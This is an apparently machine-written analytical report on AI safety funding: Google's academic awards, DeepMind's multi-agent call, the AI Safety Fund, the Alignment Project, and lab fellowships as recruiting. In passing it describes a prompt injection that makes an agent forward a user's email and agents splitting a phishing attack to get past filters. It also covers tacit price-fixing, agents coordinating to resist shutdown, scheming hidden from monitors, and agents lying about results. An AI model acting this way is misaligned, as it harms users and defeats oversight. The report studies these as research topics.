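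In the call for those 20 awards, *AI for Privacy, Safety, and Security*, Google asked mainly for ways to use AI to protect people and computer systems. The call mentioned alignment once, along with watermarking, as an example of a safeguard.

Google's list of recipients gives only project titles, so any classification is approximate. This section counts a project as alignment research if its main aim seems to be making an AI system do what its developer or user wants. It excludes projects that use AI to protect software or people, and projects about people misusing AI.

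| Main subject | Projects | What the titles cover |
|---|---|---|
| Computer security with the help of AI | 8 | Generating exploits; analyzing logs; finding vulnerabilities; malware defence; security operations centers; writing secure code; patching hardware protocols; understanding software |
| Privacy, scams, abuse and misuse | 7 | Sharing information online; models' ability to infringe privacy; detecting scams; warning about scams; auditing malicious uses of AI; tracing AI-made media; preventing child sexual abuse |
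| Security and safety of AI agents | 4 | Securing systems of several agents; a secure protocol for agents; system prompt safety; protecting agents from manipulation |
| AI literacy and governance | 1 | Documentation of models for the public sector |

By this rule, four of the 20 projects are alignment research. One is Vitaly Shmatikov's project at Cornell University on protecting agents from manipulation. For example, a web page that a user asks an agent to summarize might contain hidden instructions to forward the user's email to a stranger. An agent that followed them would fail to do what its user wanted.

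Many researchers would call that a security problem, because the failure requires an attacker. Excluding such problems leaves at most one project, on system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), and its title is ambiguous. A generous reader might add the project on writing secure code, since most users presumably want secure code. The count could therefore be anything from zero to five. None of the 20 titles mentions interpretability, deception by models, or the supervision of systems more capable than people.

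Even at the maximum of $100,000 each, the four projects would have cost Google $400,000, less than half of what OpenAI's nonprofit paid Carnegie Mellon alone in Superalignment grants.

The first round of awards was larger, with 95 projects, but their topics were no closer to alignment. The nearest category was "Trust & Safety", with 21 projects, mostly on misinformation, scams and online abuse. One of the few projects about a model's own behavior studied bias in which requests language models refuse. Google has long used "safety" to mean protecting people online, so the category's name is not a reason to count this useful research as alignment funding.

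Google dropped the AI safety category from the next round, in 2026, and asked only for work on quantum computing, according to its *Application Companion*. Research Connect's *Two Calls Launched Under the Google Academic Research Awards for 2026* describes one call on algorithms for early quantum computers and another on the security of those computers. Google may bring the AI safety category back, but a professor who won in 2025 could not apply for a second year of funding in it in 2026.

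### The multi-agent call of June 2026

On 11 June 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners announced a much larger and more ambitious joint funding call, worth up to $10 million.

The partners were Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded; the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation by AI systems; and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Google.org supported the call.

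Applicants could ask for one or two years of funding, with up to $300,000 for exploratory work or $300,000 to $1 million for a larger project. The full $10 million would pay for ten projects at $1 million each, or 33 at $300,000. Universities and nonprofits anywhere in the world could lead a project, but companies couldn't. Independent researchers could apply if they found an eligible organization to manage the money. Applications closed on 8 August.

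Tests of a single model can miss problems that arise between agents. For example, suppose two shops sell the same lamp, which costs each of them $10. Every day 100 customers buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices match. Each shop has an agent that sets the price every morning, with instructions to earn as much as possible. Both charge $14, so each shop earns $200 a day.

A tester might check one of these agents against a rival whose price never changes. The agent cuts its price to $13, wins all 100 customers and earns $300 a day, so it appears to compete normally.

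In the real market, the rival is also an agent, and it matches the price cut the next morning. The first shop earns $300 once and $150 a day after that. After three days it has earned no more than if it had left the price alone, and from the fourth day it has earned less. Two agents that can foresee this may both stay at $14 indefinitely, fixing the price without exchanging a message. The tester's results did not show this.

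The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners also want tests for groups of agents that split up a task to get past safety filters. A model might refuse to run a phishing attack, but one agent could ask a second for a list of a company's staff, a third for a friendly email from the IT department, and a fourth for a login page. Each request looks ordinary, so the group could carry out the attack even if every agent passed its own safety test.

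The call has four priority areas:

- **Sandboxes and testbeds.** These are simulated settings, such as markets, where researchers can safely watch many agents interact. The funders stress this area because the rest of the research depends on it. A small model is cheap enough to run in thousands of copies, but it may not behave like a frontier model, so they also want to know when a small model is a fair substitute.
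- **The science of agent networks.** Researchers would study how a group's behavior depends on its size and on the agents in it, including whether a group can suddenly acquire abilities that none of its members has.
- **Agent infrastructure.** Agents need ways to prove their identity, build a reputation and make binding commitments. Human methods may not work, because an agent with a bad reputation can be deleted and replaced by a fresh copy. The funders want people to test and strengthen existing systems, such as A2A, a protocol for communication between agents that Google introduced.
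- **Oversight and control.** This covers detecting collusion, tracing a failure back to the agents that caused it, and finding ways to stop it. One option is to limit how fast agents may act, which could keep a chain of automatic reactions from getting out of hand before anyone notices.

The funders exclude "toy systems", such as simple pricing games, unless the researchers have a credible way to extend the results to realistic agents. The example of the two lamp shops would therefore not qualify as it stands. A better proposal would put frontier models with memory and tools into a realistic marketplace and test whether they keep prices high.

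### Whether this is alignment research

Each lamp agent does exactly what its owner wants, and the customers lose. If alignment means doing what developers and users intend, both agents may be perfectly aligned. The phishing example is closer to an alignment failure, because the developers wanted their models to refuse.

Some topics in the call are clearly alignment research, such as how to control a group of agents that may be working together to defeat the controls, and how to test whether agents would coordinate to resist being shut down. But the funders exclude work on the alignment, interpretability and oversight of individual agents, which is what most alignment researchers work on. The call would not fund a study of why a single model deceives its user, for example.

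The funders say they left out some topics because other channels already cover them. Such channels exist in the field as a whole, but it's hard to find one among Google's own programs for academics.

Google DeepMind does a lot of safety research itself. Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe its AGI Safety and Alignment Team in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* as the main group at the company working directly on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI. They write that the team now focuses more on getting its work into production. The company may think its own staff can handle the problems of a single model, but that no one company can study a market full of other companies' agents. That would be a good reason to fund outside research on such markets, though Google hasn't said this is how it decides.

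### Who pays and who chooses

None of the partners appears to have published its share of the $10 million, so Google's part could be most of the money or very little. The phrase "supported by Google.org" might mean that Google's cash comes from its charitable arm while DeepMind mainly contributes expertise, but this is a guess.

The partners also don't seem to have pooled their money. The Cooperative AI Foundation refers to "the specific party or parties funding your project", which suggests that each funder pays for particular projects. If the award announcements say who funded each project, outsiders will be able to work out each partner's share.

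The partners consider applications jointly, but they haven't explained who decides when they disagree, or whether DeepMind could pay for a project the others reject. DeepMind has less control than OpenAI had over the Fast Grants, but it still helps choose which projects to fund.

Decisions were due in autumn 2026, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, but no recipients' names appeared to be public by late November.

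### Students and fellows

Google DeepMind doesn't seem to run its own alignment fellowship or student program. Its Research Ready program pays for students from under-represented backgrounds to spend part of a summer doing AI research in university departments. In 2026, the University of Cambridge offered eight-week placements on projects related to AI in general.

People who want a mentor from DeepMind's safety staff can apply to MATS instead. MATS's page *Google DeepMind* lists mentors from the company, including Victoria Krakovna, who studies deceptive models and how to control them. The suggested projects include finding out why agents lie about their results and what happens when developers train a model that has a secret. These projects are much closer to alignment than anything on Google's list of academic awards. An independent organization runs MATS, and DeepMind contributes its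 researchers' time.

### University gifts compared with mentored fellowships

Google's university gifts buy more research time per dollar than Anthropic's fellowships. At Google's maximum gift size, $1 million pays for ten projects of about a year each, or about ten years of work if each project supports one graduate student. At Anthropic's 2026 rates, the same sum pays for eight fellows for four months, or less than three years of work. Anthropic's figure includes a large compute budget, but even without it, $1 million would cover only about five years. Gifts cost less partly because the university already employs the professor who supervises the student.

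Gifts also reach people who can't meet Anthropic's work-permit rules. Google's 2025 winners came from 12 countries. The winners' students can keep working on a problem after the funded year ends if their professor finds more money. Because no company supervises the students, they can pursue questions that company researchers would not have suggested.

A mentor at a frontier lab knows which methods have already failed there and can keep a fellow from wasting months on one of them. The fellowship's compute budget also pays for experiments that a student on a $100,000 award couldn't afford. Four months in a mentored fellowship may well produce more than a year of working alone, especially for someone new to the field. Anthropic's program has produced well-known alignment papers, while Google doesn't appear to have published an account of what its safety awards achieved.

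Companies can get alignment research from outsiders without supervising them closely. OpenAI's Fast Grants, like Google's awards, were mostly gifts to universities, and they paid for work on interpretability and learning from unreliable data. The difference is that OpenAI asked for alignment research, while Google asked for research on privacy and security. Google could keep its present system and change the topic to alignment. Twenty awards of $100,000 would cost $2 million, a tenth of what Google.org gave to its AI for Science fund.

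## Two funds that pool company money: the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project

A company that pays into a pooled fund normally lets someone else choose the grant winners, whereas Google DeepMind helps choose them in its multi-agent call. The two main pooled funds are the AI Safety Fund, which four AI companies and several philanthropists set up in 2023, and the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in 2025.

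A company that gives up control over which projects get funded can't direct the money to the questions that matter most for its own models, and it doesn't get to know promising researchers before its rivals do. It also shares the credit with every other donor and may end up paying for work that embarrasses it.

In return, other donors share the cost. Much safety research benefits every lab, so each lab has a reason to wait for another to pay for it. Suppose a test for dangerous capabilities costs $1 million to build and would be worth $400,000 to each of four companies. No company would build it alone, but if each pays $250,000, each comes out $150,000 ahead.

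Outsiders will also give more weight to a model passing a safety test if its developer didn't pick the tester. And a donor avoids the work of running a program, which can be considerable. OpenAI, for example, got 2,700 proposals for the Fast Grants.

### How the AI Safety Fund began

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund on 25 October 2023 through the Frontier Model Forum, which they had founded. The Packard and McGovern foundations, Eric Schmidt and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn also contributed, and the donors committed over $10 million in total. They don't appear to have published how much each committed. If the four companies had paid $10 million and the philanthropists nothing, the companies would have averaged $2.5 million each, a third of what OpenAI later gave to the Alignment Project.

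The companies had a political reason to set up the fund. Earlier in 2023, they had promised the White House that they would help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities in their systems. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* calls the fund "an important part of fulfilling this commitment". A company can keep this promise without choosing the grantees itself.

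The promise also helps explain what the fund pays for. Its main purpose was to develop evaluations, which measure what a model can do, and methods for red teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model do something harmful. Some of this is alignment research, but much of it concerns what a criminal could do with a model that follows instructions perfectly.

The Meridian Institute, an American nonprofit consultancy with a background in subjects such as climate and food, ran the fund at first. The forum's documents also call the administrator Meridian Prime. An advisory committee of outside experts, experts from AI companies, and people with grantmaking experience supported it. Meridian said in *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) that it would draw on the technical expertise of the forum's member companies. So the companies could advise the fund from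 the beginning, although Meridian administered it independently.

The fund awarded its first grants in April 2024 to researchers it had approached, without an open competition. Meridian also limited funding to research on deployed versions of models, according to a restriction published by the Frontier Model Forum. This spared the companies from showing outsiders anything unreleased, but grantees could find a dangerous ability only after the public had access to it.

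### Two biological benchmarks

Two of the fund's projects had produced results by June 2025. Both are benchmarks (standard sets of questions for comparing models) about biological weapons.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, built the Virology Capabilities Test to measure whether a model can help with practical problems in a virus laboratory. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, the test has 322 expert-validated questions on methods that could be used in both medicine and weapons. The questions come with original photographs and microscope images.

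This is worth measuring because an attacker without laboratory training is more likely to get stuck when an experiment fails for no obvious reason than when looking for textbook knowledge, which a library can supply. A model that does well on such questions might take the place of the experienced colleague who would normally help. Developers can use the test to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, and SecureBio has made it available to their safety teams, regulators and academics.

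Nemesys Insights, a research company, divided a bacterial attack into the steps an attacker would have to complete and wrote about 1,000 prompts to cover them. A developer can use a model's answers to see which steps the model makes easier and put safeguards there first.

A set of prompts like this is dangerous if it shows an attacker what to ask, so in June 2025 the data and papers were still awaiting a review of whether publishing them would do harm. The first paper, by Ackerman and colleagues, came out later that year. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites it, which is a small sign that other researchers have started to use the work.

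Neither benchmark can show whether a novice who gets good answers could then do the laboratory work. The forum is funding a separate trial to test this with Sentinel Bio, a charity that works to prevent pandemics. One group of novices will attempt a laboratory procedure with help from a leading AI model, and the other will have only the internet. The forum hasn't said whether the AI Safety Fund is paying for any of the trial.

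### The second cohort

Late in 2024 the fund asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content such as AI-made images. It received over 100 proposals and chose 11, which the Frontier Model Forum announced in December 2025. The 11 grantees had received more than $5 million, an average of at least $450,000 each. That average is four or five times the size of Google's largest 2025 awards to professors.

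The table groups the grantees by the subject that their project titles suggest.

| Subject | Grantees |
|---|---|
| Biology and weapons | California Institute of Technology; Faculty AI; FutureHouse; SecureBio |
| Cybersecurity | Morgan State University; Nemesys Insights; University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign |
| Oversight and behavior of AI systems | Apollo Research; FAR.AI; Institute for Decentralized AI; University of Toronto |

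SecureBio's project could also go in another row, since it tests whether AI agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. SecureBio and Nemesys had already completed work with the fund's support. Funding groups that have done good work before makes sense, though it leaves fewer places for newcomers.

At most four of the projects are alignment research. The clearest example is Apollo Research's project to build monitors that detect scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. The monitors are "black box", meaning they use only what the agent reads, writes and does, not its internals, so an outside group can develop them without a company's private weights. However, an agent might learn to keep signs of scheming out of its visible behavior.

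The Toronto project studies sanctioning, meaning whether AI agents will reward or punish one another to keep a group working together. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on the same subject and has a co-author at the University of Toronto. Its acknowledgments list several funders but not the AI Safety Fund, so the grant isn't known to have funded it, though it shows how such research works.

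In the experiment, seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a game. In each round every player gets 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The researchers multiply the pot by 1.6 and share it equally. If all seven players are in one group and a player contributes *c* tokens, that player ends the round with

20 − *c* + (1.6 × total contributions) ÷ 7

Each token in the pot creates 1.6 tokens for the group but returns only about 0.23 to the player who gave it. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. But a selfish player is better off giving nothing, whatever the others do. Companies face much the same choice when deciding whether to pay for research that helps all of them.

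Before contributing, players choose between a group with sanctions and a group without. Members of the sanctioning group get another 20 tokens, which they can keep or spend. Each token they spend either rewards another player with one token or punishes that player by taking away three.

Llama 3.3 70B, a conventional language model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about the same as people in an earlier experiment. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering, contributed 5.4. Its explanations often included the argument that giving nothing would maximize its payoff. The other reasoning models also contributed less on average than any of the conventional ones.

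Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't automatically make models more cooperative. That seems right, but the players weren't told what to aim for. A model trained on textbook problems might reasonably have treated the game as one and given the textbook answer. It might behave differently if its user had asked it to help the group. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and two of the nine versions had only one run each. Cooperation between agents also isn't always good for people, as in the example of the two lamp sellers who kept their prices high.

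### The Forum takes over

On 12 May 2025 the Meridian Institute (2025) announced that it was closing after 28 years, though the forum dates the announcement to June. It blamed a shrinking supply of new work and poor funding for American nonprofits, and its chair said, "We're out of runway." It planned to lay off most of its staff and finish closing by the end of September.

Nothing in that explanation concerns AI or a disagreement with the fund's donors, so there is no reason to think the companies pushed Meridian out. But the companies did decide to have the Frontier Model Forum manage the fund directly. As some of the richest companies in the world, they could presumably have found and paid another independent administrator.

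The forum is a nonprofit whose members are AI companies. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. One of the fund's stated purposes is to enable independent testing of frontier models, but the forum, whose members make those models, now manages the fund's money.

This makes the fund less independent, which matters more for some kinds of research than for others. The members compete with each other, so none of them could easily use the fund to protect only its own models. Anthropic and Google might not mind much if a grantee embarrassed OpenAI. The greater risk is that the fund won't support research every member would dislike, such as a study arguing that none of them tests its models for long enough before release. A manager who answers to all of them has little reason to fund such a study,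 and nobody would hear about a proposal the forum quietly turned down.

The second cohort is only a partial test of this. It includes Apollo's work on scheming, whose results could embarrass several members, so the forum doesn't avoid every awkward subject. But the fund had asked for these proposals while Meridian was still in charge. The forum describes the selection only as "a rigorous review process", and it isn't clear how much of the review Meridian had finished or who made the final decisions.

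The forum could restore some of the lost independence fairly easily. For its laboratory trial with Sentinel Bio, it has promised that an independent board of biosafety and security experts will review the results and decide whether and when to release them. A similar board could choose the fund's grantees, and the forum could publish its members' names.

The Frontier Model Forum doesn't seem to have published the fund's current balance or the cost of its first round of grants. If the total was only slightly above $10 million, the second cohort used about half of it, leaving roughly $5 million minus the cost of the first round. The forum plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks". That is a reasonable use for a small sum, but whoever decides what counts as an urgent bottleneck will have a lot of influence over the research. In August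 2026 the forum's *AI Safety Fund* page still listed two rounds of grants and no news since December 2025.

### OpenAI joins the Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, the larger of the two funds, in July 2025 with over £15 million. Its first backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, two Canadian research bodies and several British and private funders. In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, an Australian government institute and others joined, and the total rose to £27 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

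OpenAI contributed £5.6 million ($7.5 million), nearly half of the increase, and is the only company whose contribution has a published value. The institute gives no value for the compute from Anthropic and Amazon, and it doesn't specify what Microsoft contributed. Google, a founding donor of the AI Safety Fund, isn't on the Alignment Project's list of backers.

OpenAI had run the Fast Grants itself, but it relied on the institute for its 2026 gift. OpenAI pointed out in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that the institute already had a way to choose grantees and a large stock of proposals that experts had reviewed. This let OpenAI fund research almost immediately without hiring anyone to read applications, which probably appealed to a company that had closed the team behind its last large grant program.

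OpenAI's main argument was that outsiders should do "uncorrelated" work in case today's main methods stop working. It also wrote that labs have no particular advantage in many useful kinds of research. Suppose ten approaches to alignment each have a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is about 65% if they are independent, but only 10% if they rest on a shared assumption that makes them succeed or fail together.

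No real set of projects is that independent, and nobody knows the true chances. Still, the argument supports letting others choose the projects. If OpenAI picked them all itself, its choices would probably reflect the beliefs that guide its own research, so the projects would be more likely to fail when that research failed.

### From 800 applications to 60 grants

The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute judged them on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical usefulness, and the strength of the team. It shortlisted 101, about one in eight.

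The shortlisted applicants then worked with the institute's staff on their budgets, plans and explanations of how the research would make AI safer. This must have helped economists and mathematicians who knew little about alignment. It also gave the institute a chance to steer the projects towards its own view of the field. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 got funding.

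About 7.5% of applicants therefore won funding, compared with roughly 10% for the AI Safety Fund's second cohort and under 2% for OpenAI's Fast Grants. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000 if the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects. At that average, the original £15 million would have paid for 33 projects, and OpenAI's gift for about 12.

OpenAI says that its money doesn't "influence the existing process" and allows the fund to support more proposals that have already passed review. This is easy to believe for the first round, because OpenAI announced its gift on 19 February 2026, after the experts had reviewed the proposals, so applicants had written them without knowing that it would be a donor. If the institute used the gift to fund proposals further down its list, OpenAI in effect paid for the lowest-ranked projects that received money, which a company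 trying to pick favorites would be unlikely to do.

Donors can still influence the project indirectly. Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board, was on the project's advisory board before the gift. The UK AI Security Institute attributes the assessment to its reviewers and moderation board, and it is unclear whether Kolter took part. A fund that hopes for a second gift also has a reason not to annoy the donor. The institute also depends on AI companies for access to their models, and it advertises its "priority access to top models" to potential recruits. It would lose a great deal if the companies stopped cooperating, whether or not they gave money to the fund.

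Even so, the Alignment Project is by far the more independent of the two funds. The institute that runs it answers to the British government, and companies are only some of the project's many backers.

### Projects that few companies would fund alone

The institute described three of the 60 projects in some detail. All were just starting, so these are plans.

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building Scientist AI, a system meant to help people understand things without pursuing goals of its own. Most AI companies are instead trying to make agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. One part of Scientist AI tracks where information comes from, so that the system can distinguish "a person on a forum claims that this drug is safe" from "this drug is safe". Another part proposes hypotheses and passes them to a checker in ordinary language, so people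 can follow the exchange. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, hoping that a system with no aims has no reason to deceive anyone.

A company that makes its money from agents has little commercial reason to develop an alternative to them. The approach may also fail because customers who want work done may choose an agent anyway. Scientist AI could still be useful as a check on other companies' agents. Readable exchanges between its parts would help only if they reflect how the system actually reaches its answers, and a system can give a clear but inaccurate explanation.

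The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are leading a project on mechanism design, the study of how to write rules so that self-interested participants produce a good result. Auction rules, for example, affect whether bidders reveal what they would really pay. Bergemann, Morris and their colleagues want to apply mechanism design to AI systems that users and developers can't fully check.

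Part of their project concerns memory. Developers can build AI systems that forget information on request, which people can't do. For example, a company may want to sell a secret recipe. The buyer won't pay without knowing what it is, but has no need to pay after learning it. An AI inspector could read the recipe, report only whether it meets the buyer's requirements, and then forget it. Rules of this kind might also let one company check another's safety claims without learning its secrets.

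A lab might well pay for research on a narrow version of this, but the economists also want to give governments tools for controlling how AI systems behave. A lab that funded that work would be paying for ideas about how governments could regulate it, and such theory can take years to produce anything usable, so the project is a good fit for a pooled fund.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. Many settings of the weights can fit the training data about equally well, but the resulting models may behave differently in new situations. No one can predict which of these settings today's optimizers will reach. Silverstein and a colleague, Bruno De Luca, designed an optimizer whose behavior follows a known probability distribution. If it works on large models, developers could estimate before training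 how likely they are to get an undesirable model, and perhaps steer training away from one.

This project is the weakest example of research that companies would neglect, because it will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster, and any AI company would like to train its models for less. But a company might not fund the work on predictability, especially if a more predictable optimizer turned out to be slower.

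### The second round that was due in summer 2026

When the UK AI Security Institute announced the 60 grants in February, it wrote that applications for the next round would open that summer. By August, it had written on the project's site that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants.

It gave no reason there. The simplest explanation would be a lack of money. The institute says the first round awarded over £27 million, the whole announced total, so a second round of the same size would need new contributions. The institute may also have wanted its alignment staff to concentrate on the 60 projects they had promised to help. Both explanations are guesses. The other grants could also cover much of the same research.

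The delay is hardest on the 41 shortlisted teams that didn't get funding. They had already written full proposals with the institute's help and would have had the best chance of winning in the summer.

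## How well the programs work as recruiting, and who loses the people hired

A company that pays into a pooled fund learns little about the researchers it supports. Anthropic, by contrast, watches its fellows work for four months and, by its own count, has hired over 35% of past fellows. The others took what they had learned elsewhere. A standard economic model predicts that no company would pay for training that people can take to other employers.

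### Why a company would train people who can leave

Economists call training "general" when it is useful to many employers. Learning to run experiments on language models is one example, because every AI lab needs people who can do it. In 1964 the economist Gary Becker argued that employers in a competitive labour market won't pay for general training. If a company spends $5,000 on a course that makes a worker worth $1,000 a week to every employer in town, it has to pay that worker $1,000 a week or a rival will, so it never gets its $5,000 back. Workers must therefore pay for the training themselves, usually by accepting low wages while they learn.

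Autor (2001), in *Why Do Temporary Help Firms Provide Free General Skills Training?*, studied temp agencies, which seem to break this rule. In 1994, 78% of American temp agency offices offered training, mostly in computer skills. The agencies generally covered the cost, and trainees didn't have to take a job afterwards. Most temps left the industry within three months, so training them looked like a bad investment.

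Autor's explanation is that training lets the agency find out who is good. Able people get more out of a course, so offering one attracts them even if the agency pays slightly less. The agency then tests its trainees and learns how able each one is before other employers do.

Suppose one trainee is worth $14 an hour and another $10. An outside employer who can't tell them apart might offer either of them $12. The agency can keep the better one for slightly more than $12 and make nearly $2 an hour, which pays for the course.

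The model predicts that agencies that train pay lower wages, and that where agencies compete harder, they train more and the wage gap is smaller. Autor found all three patterns in government data covering about a third of American temps. Clients also used temp work to try out workers, and in a typical month they directly hired between 11% and 18% of the temps working for them.

Fellowships resemble this arrangement in several ways. A fellow's stipend works out to about $200,000 a year. Ryan Kidd, who helps run the MATS mentoring program, estimated in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that a junior software engineer joining a frontier lab might earn around $350,000. On that rough figure, a fellow costs Anthropic about $49,000 less in pay over 17 weeks than a junior employee would. Anthropic has also raised its stipend since the pilot, and OpenAI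 offers the same amount. This is roughly what Autor's model would predict for companies competing for the same people, but two companies are too few to test the model.

The parallel with temp agencies is weaker on privacy, because an agency keeps its test scores in its files while most fellows publish their work. Only the mentor knows who had the main idea and how much help the fellow needed, but a frank reference would share much of that with a rival. Anthropic's more lasting advantage is probably that it can make an offer before anyone else has seen the results, to someone who already knows the team.

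### What four months can show

MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 about how AI safety organizations hire. They learned more about a candidate from working with them directly, or from a trusted colleague who had, than from credentials, interviews or even publications. They gave little weight to professors' references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

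A hypothetical example shows how much a better test can improve hiring. Suppose 30 of 100 finalists would become strong researchers. If interviewers judge each finalist correctly 70% of the time, they pass 21 of the strong candidates but also 21 of the other 70, so half of those hired are poor choices. If a four-month project identifies candidates correctly 90% of the time, 27 strong candidates and seven others pass, so about four in five of those hired are good choices.

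Several months may not be long enough to tell whether someone can do research independently. Some of the people MATS interviewed found that three-month projects often didn't distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. Anthropic's fellowship is just a month longer, and fellows work on projects proposed by mentors, so a fellow who seems promising could be good mainly at carrying out other people's ideas. Anthropic can extend the fellowship if it is still unsure.

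Other employers suggested four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce much less research. That would appeal to a company interested only in recruiting, so Anthropic's choice of four months and a public output suggests that it wants the research as well.

The trial is also a poor test for some jobs. Frontier labs need engineers who can build safety measures into a commercial model without making it worse at other tasks. MATS found that labs mostly fill these jobs from their existing engineering staff. A fellow who uses public tools never works in a lab's own code, so the mentor learns little about whether they could.

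### What each hire costs

At 2026 rates, 17 weeks of stipend cost $65,450 and four months of compute cost up to $60,000, for a total of about $125,000 per fellow. If 35% of fellows join the company, it pays for nearly three fellowships for every person it hires:

$125,450 ÷ 0.35 ≈ $358,000

This figure excludes benefits, office space and mentors' time. The table repeats the calculation for other hiring rates and shows the cost without compute, since the company could count compute as research spending. The range of hiring rates matches the share of fellows who Anthropic says received offers in earlier cohorts.

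| Share of fellows hired | Cost per hire, stipend and compute | Cost per hire, stipend only |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $502,000 | $262,000 |
| 35% | $358,000 | $187,000 |
| 50% | $251,000 | $131,000 |

Counting compute as research is reasonable, because a salaried researcher doing the same experiments would have used about as much of it. But it is just as reasonable to count the fellow's labour as research. If Anthropic would have paid $100,000 for the research that an average fellow produces, only about $25,000 of the $125,000 cost per fellow is for recruiting, or $73,000 per hire. If the research is worth the full $125,000, recruiting costs the company nothing. It is quite possible that the research is worth that much, since fellowships and similar programs have produced most of the Alignment Science team's recent papers.

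An adjustment in the other direction is also necessary, because some of these people would have joined Anthropic anyway. The figure that matters for recruiting is

cost per extra hire = (stipend + compute − value of research) ÷ (share hired × share of hires who would not otherwise have joined)

If the research is worth what the compute cost, and half the people hired would have joined anyway, each extra hire costs $374,000. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what the research is worth or how many would have joined anyway, and Anthropic may not know either.

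If a mentor earned $1 million a year and gave a fellow a tenth of their time, that time would add $33,000 to the cost per fellow, or $95,000 per hire. Kidd guessed that mid-level safety staff at frontier labs earn $1 million a year, but said he had no private data.

The basic figure of $358,000 is close to Kidd's estimate of a year's pay for a junior engineer, which would make it a very expensive finder's fee. A recruitment agency that charged a quarter of the first year's pay would get $87,500, though frontier labs don't publish what they pay recruiters. But an agency's candidate is still unproven as a researcher, and a mistaken hire who stays for a year on $350,000 costs almost as much as three fellowships.

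Fellows may also help teams that have reached an internal limit on staff numbers. Some large organizations told MATS that such limits prevented them from hiring even when they could have supervised more people. Another company employs Anthropic's fellows, so an Anthropic team might be able to take them on without using up a permanent position, even in a year with no hiring budget.

### How MATS compares

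MATS has no research jobs to fill, so it measures success by how many of its alumni work in AI safety anywhere. MATS reports that about 80% of its 446 alumni work in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field. Kidd said that some of the 80% were independent researchers living on grants, which is much less secure than a job at Anthropic.

MATS's figure is more than twice Anthropic's, but the two measure different outcomes. MATS counts a fellow who goes to Google DeepMind as a success, while an Anthropic fellow who does the same lowers Anthropic's conversion rate. A fair comparison would need the share of Anthropic's fellows who work in AI safety for any employer, which Anthropic hasn't published.

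MATS has published several surveys and follow-ups:

| Group | Who answered | What they were doing |
|---|---|---|
| First four programs, surveyed in 2024 | 72 alumni, a 46% response rate | 49% working or interning on alignment; 29% doing alignment research independently |
| Extension phase in spring 2024 | Scholars followed up after about five months | 61% working full-time on AI safety; 33% doing independent research |
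| All cohorts, surveyed in the third quarter of 2025 | 123 alumni who chose to respond | 83% to 100% of each recent cohort at AI safety organizations |

Richards, summarising the 2024 survey, combined the two kinds of alignment work and found that 78% of respondents worked on alignment. If none of the alumni who didn't reply worked on alignment, the true share would be 36%, and if all of them did, it would be 90%. Alumni with good news are more likely to fill in a survey, so the true share is probably below 78%, but the survey can't show how far below.

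The 2025 results are even less reliable. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond. Its table lists 50% to 100% of each cohort at a "frontier lab" and lists mostly the same people at AI safety organizations. Because the categories overlap, the table doesn't show how many alumni joined a lab.

Asked in the 2025 survey how MATS had affected them, 32 respondents mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. As with Autor's temps, training seems to help partly by teaching skills and partly by showing employers who is good.

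MATS fellows publish at roughly the same rate as Anthropic's. According to MATS, three-quarters of the fellows in its 2024 extension released a paper, blog post or piece of code. The figure for Anthropic's fellows is over 65%, but the two programs define publishing differently, and the extension gave MATS fellows extra time after the main program.

Anthropic's program is also more selective than MATS. Larkin cites an estimate that it accepted about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants. For summer 2026, MATS made about 120 offers from some 2,200 applicants, or about 5.5%. This difference in selection alone should make Anthropic's alumni do better on almost any measure of later careers, even if the program taught them nothing.

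MATS also has mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and its alumni often end up at labs. Some no longer work on safety. One of the 72 alumni in the 2024 survey was working on capabilities, meaning making models more powerful. MATS later listed two alumni at Anthropic who worked wholly or partly on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. More recently, someone at MATS commented that its alumni held eight safety jobs for every capabilities job, so about 11% of those jobs were in capabilities.

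### The case that the programs enlarge the field

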